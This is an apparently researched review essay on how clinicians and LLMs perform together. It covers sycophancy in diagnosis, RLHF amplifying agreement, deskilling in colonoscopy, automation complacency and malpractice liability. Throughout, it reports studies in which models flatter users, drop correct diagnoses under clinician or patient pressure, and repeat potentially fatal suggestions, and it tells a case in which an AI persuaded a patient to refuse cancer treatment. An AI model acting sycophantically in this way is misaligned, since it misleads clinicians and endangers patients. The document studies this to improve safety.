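Suppose the woman with a blood clot in the earlier example sees a doctor who already suspects pneumonia. The doctor describes her symptoms and X-ray to an LLM, adds that it looks like pneumonia, and asks for an opinion. The LLM explains how pneumonia would account for each finding and recommends an antibiotic. The doctor treats this as a second opinion, becomes more confident and stops looking for other causes, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

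How much the doctor's confidence should rise depends on how likely the LLM was to agree with a wrong diagnosis. In this invented example, the doctor starts out 60% sure of pneumonia and the LLM agrees:

| How the LLM behaves | Agrees if the doctor is right | Agrees if the doctor is wrong | Confidence the doctor should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers independently | 85% | 15% | 89% |
| Leans towards the doctor's view | 95% | 60% | 70% |
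| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% |

A doctor who takes the reply as independent will be 89% sure in all three situations.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly logical person can be misled by an AI that picks examples to fit their idea. If the person takes the examples for a fair sample, each one makes them surer without bringing them closer to the truth. The researchers tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 supplied new sequences.

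Only 5.9% of participants using the default model found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Among those given random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The default model had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Both misled people with true examples, and an LLM could do the same to a doctor by listing only the findings that fit pneumonia. But a five-minute puzzle is very different from clinical work, and no group worked without an AI.

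*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, found signs of the same false confirmation. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, while others gave their own diagnoses before the AI responded. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time when the AI went second, but only 3% of the time when it went first. Yet 97% of one group and 96% of the other said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Clinicians seem to have been as reassured by an AI that repeated their diagnoses as by one that gave an independent opinion, although the survey did not ask about individual cases.

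Some clinicians use AI for reassurance. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, many described it as a "validator" of decisions they had already made. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's error and a model's confident reply could reinforce each other. It also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether they thought it came from an AI or a radiologist, so this reinforcement does not depend on special trust in machines.

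### Why training on approval encourages agreement

Developers commonly refine an LLM with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model learns from their choices to score answers. The developers then adjust the LLM to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with the user, the score will reward agreement.

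Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this preference grows during training. In an idealised version of the process, the chance of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose an LLM initially endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and endorsements score one point higher than corrections. The share of endorsements rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. A mild preference for endorsements among the people giving feedback can therefore make the model endorse false beliefs much more often.

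Training does not always increase sycophancy. If corrections score higher than agreement, the same formula makes agreement rarer, and if the model almost never endorsed the false belief before training, there is little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that agreement often scored higher and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

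People's ratings of chatbots suggest that developers can't rely on users to reward accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions with it or use it for feedback on their emails. When simulated users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. But participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. They did not rate openly flattering versions above the default, so they may have disliked being corrected more than they enjoyed extra praise. These were not medical conversations, but a hospital that chose an LLM by asking its doctors which one they liked could also end up with a less accurate one.

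### How a clinician's reasoning steers the model

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how far clinicians' input moves an LLM's advice, using 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, because some models can generate more or less reasoning before they answer.

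Each version first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then repeated the task with a clinician's notes attached and an instruction to analyse the case independently instead of mimicking the clinician. The expert notes included the correct diagnosis. To make the flawed notes, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

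Expert notes raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and every model version improved. Flawed notes lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

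These averages overstate the benefit of sharing one's reasoning. A model could improve its score by copying the correct diagnosis from the expert notes, but a doctor who already has that diagnosis in mind gains little from seeing it repeated. Sharing hurts doctors who have missed the diagnosis and most need an independent opinion. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, 25 of the 92 sets of notes that clinicians wrote contained neither the correct diagnosis nor the steps needed to reach it.

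The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 78% of the flawed next steps that clinicians had rated potentially fatal. GPT-5 repeated 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%, each at its highest reasoning setting. A doctor who asked only once would see fewer of them. Some models would also have made the same suggestions without seeing the flawed notes. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps, for example, barely rose when it received the notes.

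In a separate test, the researchers asked each model to choose a single diagnosis. They then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 26.3% | 6.2% |

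A good adviser would often give way when the clinician is right and rarely when the clinician is wrong. GPT-4o gave way almost every time in both situations, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning was much harder to mislead, but it usually would have kept its answer even when a clinician had a sound objection. Giving reasons sometimes made a clinician less persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis in 73.9% of cases when the clinician merely asserted the wrong one, but in 42.9% when the clinician gave reasons for it.

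### Remedies for steering

Lopez and colleagues added a statement to the clinician's notes saying that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. This recovered the accuracy that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost in listing the correct diagnosis when given flawed notes, without reducing the benefit of expert notes. Telling the model that its user was inexperienced also worked. A doctor who is confidently wrong won't think to express doubt, so the software might have to add such a statement automatically.

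These prompts did not reliably stop the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without the prompts, and 37.0% to 51.9% with them, depending on the wording.

Another remedy was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. Across all models, the filtered answers repeated 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%, and kept about 73% of the helpful suggestions from the expert notes. The method worked much less well for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which repeated many of the fatal steps so consistently that the majority vote didn't remove them.

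### Pressure from doctors and patients

Models may give in more readily to doctors than to other users. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with false claims about 500 medical questions. When users challenged a correct answer, the odds that the model would adopt the false claim were 2.62 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. Some extra deference is reasonable because a physician's objection is more likely to be right, but it leaves physicians who are wrong with less protection from their mistakes than other users have.

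Most of the models usually rejected false claims. Overall, the models gave in to 7.0% of later challenges to a correct answer, and adopted a false claim in 2.5% of trials where it came with the original question. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first includes only questions that the model had initially answered correctly, and an earlier study, SycEval, found the opposite pattern. Fabricated sources made the models more likely to accept a claim that came with the question, but less likely to accept one that came later. The models' reasoning suggests that they examined the sources more closely after they had answered.

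Patients' errors can also change a model's diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases while a simulated patient repeatedly insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding new symptoms or test results. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one.

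The two newest models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis least often. When the patient suggested a close wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They adopted a made-up disease in 0% and 2.8%, compared with 50% for the older Gemma 3. However, GPT-5.6 Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close wrong diagnosis, usually to one that the patient had not named. A patient who only expressed doubt changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most patients who proposed an alternative. Doctors who test an LLM's answer by asking "are you sure?" could therefore lose a correct diagnosis.

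Manoranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, Riley's AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. He refused treatment, although two doctors who wrote a study the AI cited disagreed with the AI's conclusions. By the time he changed his mind it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

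### The Oxford trial of public use

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial mentioned earlier, which had 1,298 participants in the UK. Laypeople using chatbots identified fewer relevant conditions than either the control group or the chatbots alone. According to Reuters (2026), doctors helped write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage.

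The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (Payne, Bean and colleagues, *AI in primary care*, 2026). All three are now several generations old.

Both the participants and the models made errors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often did not know which details the model needed, and that small changes in their wording could produce very different answers. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers also read 30 conversations closely and found that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. But the models often mentioned a relevant condition that participants then left out of their final answer. Users struggled to tell which suggestions to keep because good and bad ones arrived together.

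An accurate model gave worse answers because it had incomplete information, and people then failed to use some of its good answers. Sycophancy was therefore not the main problem. Doctors should do better both at giving the model complete information and at using its good answers.

The trial is also a reason to be cautious about experiments with simulated users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with another LLM, performance looked strong. A simulated patient who states every symptom clearly, like the one in Manoranjan's study, may be easier to help than a real person.

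Newer models might get more of the missing details by asking better questions, but recent tests have not settled this. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They blame the ChatGPT Health result on the test, which made the tool choose from four lettered options and kept it from asking clarifying questions. The ChatGPT Health test also used written cases without human users, so it can't show whether people would now do better with a chatbot than without one. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a more direct test, which compares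 laypeople using the LLM DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the LLM alone and with doctors.

### The same patient, a different role

A user can change an LLM's recommendation without making any factual error. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy whose height is at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone level peaks at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test. In the United States a normal result is above 10, but many other countries use a threshold of 7, so whether he has a deficiency depends partly on where he lives. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, which might add 2 cm to his height or might add nothing.

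The researchers asked GPT-4 to consider the same case as the boy's doctor, his insurance company and his parents. Isaac Kohane, one of the paper's authors, later presented a similar example at a conference. In that example, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone as an endocrinologist but gave a scientifically grounded reason to refuse it as an insurance representative, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025).

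The two answers can differ even if both are right about the evidence, because an insurer and a doctor weigh the cost, the burden of the injections and the possible extra height differently. The role given in a prompt therefore affects which values the answer reflects, and a doctor may not know what role the software's hidden instructions have assigned. Yu and colleagues consider it useful that people can adjust a model to their own values, but ask whose values should guide it in practice. For such decisions, we can't say whether a clinician and an AI do worse together than apart until we decide what counts as a good outcome.

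### Can the loop produce a malignant meld?

For diagnoses with a correct answer, the earlier example of 1,000 cases shows what sycophancy does to the result. Let a be the chance that the AI abandons a right answer to match the clinician's wrong one, and b the chance that it abandons a wrong answer to match the clinician's right one. The number of correct joint decisions becomes:

800 + 170r(1 − a) − 120w(1 − b)

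If the AI always defers to the clinician, a and b are both 1 and the pair gets 800 cases right, the same as the clinician alone. Agreement by itself can therefore lower the pair's score below the AI's 850, but not below the clinician's 800.

An AI that never gives way produces 912 correct decisions when r = 0.8 and w = 0.2. If it gave way as often as the models in Lopez's argument test, the total would be 804 for GPT-4o, 871 for GPT-5 without reasoning and 910 for GPT-5 at its highest setting. Sycophancy would help a clinician who handles disagreements badly. An AI like GPT-4o would raise the total from 779 to just over 800 when r = 0.3 and w = 0.6, because it would drop most of its bad advice before the clinician could accept it.

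For the loop to produce a malignant meld, the AI's agreement must also stop clinicians from correcting themselves. Some of the clinician's 800 correct decisions would have begun as mistakes that the clinician noticed after ordering another test or thinking again. If false reassurance prevented 20 of those corrections, a clinician with an AI that always agreed would get 780 cases right, fewer than either would alone. An LLM could also do harm if a doctor who is right expresses doubt, the LLM switches to a third diagnosis, and the doctor follows it.

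There is little evidence that this happens to clinicians. Batista and Griffiths showed that agreement can increase confidence in wrong ideas, but their study had no unaided group, and Lopez and colleagues did not measure human decisions. The laypeople in the Oxford trial formed a malignant meld when they tried to identify conditions, but mainly because of missing information and discarded suggestions.

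The *From Tool to Teammate* trial gives some evidence that the loop isn't that harmful to clinicians' performance. When the AI gave the second opinion, it often repeated the clinicians' diagnoses, but these clinicians still did better than those with conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). They did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

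## Loss of skill, attention and responsibility

The examples so far have treated a clinician's unaided accuracy as fixed, but it can change over months of working with an AI. In the 1,000-case example, a clinician who gets 800 cases right alone and handles disagreements well (r = 0.8 and w = 0.2) gets 912 right with the AI. Suppose that after a year with the AI, the same clinician would get only 740 right alone. If r and w stay the same, the pair still gets 895 right. The clinician alone now gets 60 fewer cases right, but the pair gets only 17 fewer, so the hospital may not notice the decline. The AI even seems more useful, because the gap between working with it and without it has grown from 112 cases to 155.

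The loss is larger if the clinician also becomes worse at handling disagreements. With r = 0.5 and w = 0.6, the pair gets 784 right, fewer than the AI gets alone or the clinician used to get alone. Yet a trial would show that the AI helps, because the clinician now gets only 740 right without it. The pair is a malignant meld if the hospital compares it with the clinician's ability before the AI arrived, but not if it uses the clinician's ability now.

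### The Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through regular use of a machine. The best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

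In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. As part of a larger trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

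Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before the doctors had it. Someone who looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI raised detection by about 3 points. The drop from 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment, and nobody measured the AI alone, so the study can't establish a malignant meld. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may also have overstated its benefit, because using AI on some patients may have made the doctors worse at examining the others.

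The harm to patients is less clear than the fall in detection. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before they began using AI and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they provide no evidence that doctors missed more of the most serious growths.

### Other explanations for the fall

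Other things besides the AI changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later count leaves out the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived, so the real increase was probably larger. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long the inspections took. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

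Chance may also explain part of the fall. At the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 points, while the published counts imply falls of about 1 and 4 points at the two centres with the lowest starting rates. An unusually high rate over three months tends to drop in the next three, even without AI.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but by the same reasoning, the doctors were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A loss of attention seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was marking growths.

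In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may pay more attention to other parts, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Such a shift is possible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

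### Studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial, published in June 2026, tested what happens after doctors stop using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. (Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.)

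| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did not get significantly worse, but the trial can't rule out a meaningful decline. The confidence interval for their change allows a drop of up to about 5 points, to a final rate of 23%. The AI hadn't improved their results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

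Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided performance, the doctors were still using AI on other days. Any harm might therefore disappear once they stop using it. But doctors in a hospital that keeps its AI would remain in the same position as the Polish ones.

However, the Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* found that detection did not decline in rooms without AI. It covered 4,712 matched patients over three years at a hospital that was using AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden some loss of skill. But the result makes it harder to treat the decline seen in Poland as a normal consequence of using AI.

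*Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the evidence for deskilling as a "signal", its label for a claim that rests on a single study or on designs open to other explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese results weaken that signal. All three studies also concern spotting growths on a screen, so they are little evidence of whether doctors who use LLMs become worse at working out a diagnosis.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

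A doctor who loses a skill may be able to recover it with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never develop it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) calls this "never skilling" and also warns of "mis-skilling". Comparing doctors before and after AI can't show whether these trainees failed to develop a skill, because they have no pre-AI performance to measure. Researchers would have to compare trainees who learned with AI to those who learned without it.

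The trial of inexperienced doctors in Norway provides a partial answer. They found more polyps with AI, but once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy, the detection rate after the AI was turned off was not significantly higher than before it was introduced. Some doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting improvement. All of them had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so none had learned with AI from the start.

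In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who use AI look for its markings instead of polyps, and that trainees may therefore never learn to search properly. Such a trainee would tend to miss the same polyps as the AI, and so would catch fewer of its mistakes than a doctor who had learned to search alone.

### Why checking is hard

Checking an AI's work is tedious when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 reports and makes a serious error in 20 of them. A doctor who spends two minutes checking each report will work for more than 33 hours and find at most 20 errors, or one every 100 minutes on average. If the doctor instead approves every report unread, 98% of them will have no serious errors, and the doctor will rarely see any consequence of the other 2%.

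In their review *Automation complacency*, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting loss of vigilance as partly "learned carelessness". They argue that people adopt mental shortcuts that usually work, and that experts are no better protected than amateurs. Clinicians may not notice the problem. In a 2023 experiment the review cites, nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading influence, but the clinicians denied being misled.

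The reviewer also hasn't done the reasoning behind the answer. Saadeh and colleagues give the example of software that recommends sending a patient home with physical therapy, when the patient can't walk even on level ground and lives in a building with stairs and no lift. The recommendation may be reasonable given the medical record, so reading it more carefully won't reveal the mistake. The reviewer has to think to ask about the patient's home, as they might have done if they had planned the discharge themselves.

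Saadeh and colleagues say that if nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, the software is making the decision, even if its maker sells it as "decision support". They call this "decision substitution". Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but a second reading of a scan that is thorough enough to catch a subtle mistake may take as long as the first.

Pilots have faced similar problems for decades. Ong and colleagues describe an "automation paradox", in which automation erodes people's skills, which then makes them need more automation. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on a system to control the plane's speed without realising that they had set it up incorrectly. The plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed in San Francisco. But pilots have an advantage over doctors who use LLMs, because automatic landing systems have published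 limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots must not use them. An LLM can give a confident answer to a question it handles badly, without any comparable warning.

### The argument against relying on the clinician

In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and co-authors (2026) argue that relying on busy clinicians to catch an AI's errors also moves responsibility for safety from its developers to doctors.

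In their example, an endocrinologist uses ultrasound to examine a lump in a patient's thyroid. The doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the decision, justifying it and reassuring the patient. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient's cancer diagnosis is delayed and the doctor may face a lawsuit. So even a doctor who is confident in the first diagnosis has reasons to accept the AI's answer.

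*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a *Lancet* article, describes human oversight of medical AI as more symbolic than substantive, because time pressure and automation bias turn reviews into cursory approvals. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that physicians are poorly prepared to take final responsibility. Medical Protection (2025), which defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, also warned against overestimating human reliability, although it has an interest in limiting its members' liability.

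These arguments show that clinicians can't be relied on to catch an AI's errors, but their review can still be useful. A doctor who catches only a third of the errors still improves the result, provided they don't introduce as many new ones by overruling correct answers.

A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* accepts that a clinician's involvement isn't enough by itself, but argues that it could work if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that clinicians will remain part of many products, so developers should design AI to work alongside them instead of giving them another step to verify. Both proposals are constructive, but neither removes the conflict between checking carefully and saving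 time.

### The clinician as a "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal blame for errors they have little control over, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. For example, an AI that recommends insulin may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The doctor may not know this, but guidance from the National Health Service in England says that a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

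The argument depends on how patients sue. Under the law of England and Wales as Lawton and colleagues described it in 2024, a patient who sued the software company would have to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult and expensive with an opaque AI. Software supplied without hardware might not even count as a product. It is easier to show that the doctor was negligent. The hospital usually pays, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence, but only after the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor or hospital could then try to recover money from the software company, unless their contract rules this out.

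Blame also affects clinicians outside court. Those involved in a serious error can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and many cope by learning from what went wrong. Lawton and colleagues point out that learning is harder when nobody can explain the AI's mistake, so the only lesson may be not to use it. They expect many clinicians to respond to the legal risk by turning the AI off. But a clinician whose hospital requires the AI, or whose AI has already given its answer, can't avoid the risk that way.

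### How jurors judge disagreement

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 tested how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagreed with an AI. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists who were being sued, one for missing bleeding in a patient's brain and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient was:

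| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but participants judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. This gives radiologists a reason to follow an AI's flag even when they think it is wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and the radiologist is right about 95 of them. A radiologist who overruled every flag would miss five bleeds. If all five patients sued and won as often as in the experiment, the radiologist would lose nearly four cases, compared with nearly three without an AI. Following every flag would avoid those lawsuits but lead to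 95 unnecessary follow-ups, which are much less likely to end in court.

Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could use those findings as evidence of what the radiologist overruled.

The *NEJM AI* experiment did not test a doctor who followed an AI's advice and harmed a patient by doing so. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) did, in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Their participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Their average ratings were:

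| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

All three groups rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons. The patient came to harm in every version, so participants gave doctors credit for agreeing with the AI even though its advice had turned out badly. The German physicians matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The US results also repeat the pattern that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found among 2,000 adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

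The effect has limits. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants found accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable, because the doctor had to go against either the AI or standard care. The differences were also small, less than half a point among the laypeople. Both experiments used short written cases, but real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other.

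Jurors may also be more lenient towards a doctor who forms an independent opinion first. In a follow-up experiment with 282 people, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found fault with a radiologist who missed a brain bleed after reading the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible. Only 53% did so when the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result and still missed the bleed.

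Fear of blame can make a good pair worse by making the clinician more willing to agree with the AI, which raises w as well as r. If r rose from 0.8 to 0.95 and w from 0.2 to 0.7, the pair's correct decisions would fall from 912 to about 878. Deferring to the AI on everything would bring the total down to 850, the same as the AI alone, so it can't produce a malignant meld.

A doctor who defers to the AI only when it flags disease, and otherwise acts on their own suspicions, is following the "either may flag" rule from the earlier screening example. That rule missed very little disease, but it raised so many false alarms that it was less accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone. The doctor would be safer from lawsuits over missed disease, but more healthy patients would go through tests they didn't need.

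## Arrangements in which the pair does better

In most of the pairs described so far, the AI gives advice on every case and the clinician decides what to do with it. Researchers have tried four other arrangements. They have had the clinician and the AI form separate opinions before comparing them, limited the advice to cases where it was likely to matter, divided the cases between people and software, and let the AI make the final decision with the clinician as its adviser. Each of these can produce better decisions than clinicians make alone, but few of the studies show that the pair also does better than the AI alone.

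### Separate opinions before discussion

In the first GPT-4 trial, physicians with the model scored far below the model alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close that gap by changing how clinicians and the model work together. They gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions for handling each case in stages, without retraining it. The clinician and the model each listed possible diagnoses and next steps. The model then produced a table showing which diagnoses came from the clinician, the model or both, with a short critique of each. The clinician could discuss the case with the model before giving a final answer.

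In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. The cases and scoring were the same as in the first trial. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using only conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI system. Those initial answers also showed how well physicians did without AI.

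| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups with AI did clearly better than physicians without it, but neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The score for the AI alone comes from only 30 answers, and its median was higher, at 89.5%.

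Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the first trial to the way they tailored the model for collaboration. But the participants also had more experience with chatbots: 31% used them less than once a month, compared with 58% in the first trial. They also pasted the whole case into the system, whereas physicians in the first trial decided what to type. That change might have helped as much as the table of agreements and disagreements. The physicians who answered first also got a second chance to think about each case, which could account for some of their seven-point gain. The trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so it couldn't measure how much.

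The final diagnosis and the next steps matter most to patients. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher on these parts than physicians who answered first and then saw it. In that second group, the score rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

Neither order produced two fully independent opinions. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may defer to it, as Xu found. When physicians answered first, GPT-4 often repeated their diagnoses despite instructions to disregard them. Software could avoid both problems by giving the AI only the case and hiding its answer until the physician has committed to one, but the trial did not test this.

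In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists also made their diagnoses before they saw an AI's suggestions. Each then corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial mistakes, but they sometimes gave up correct diagnoses.

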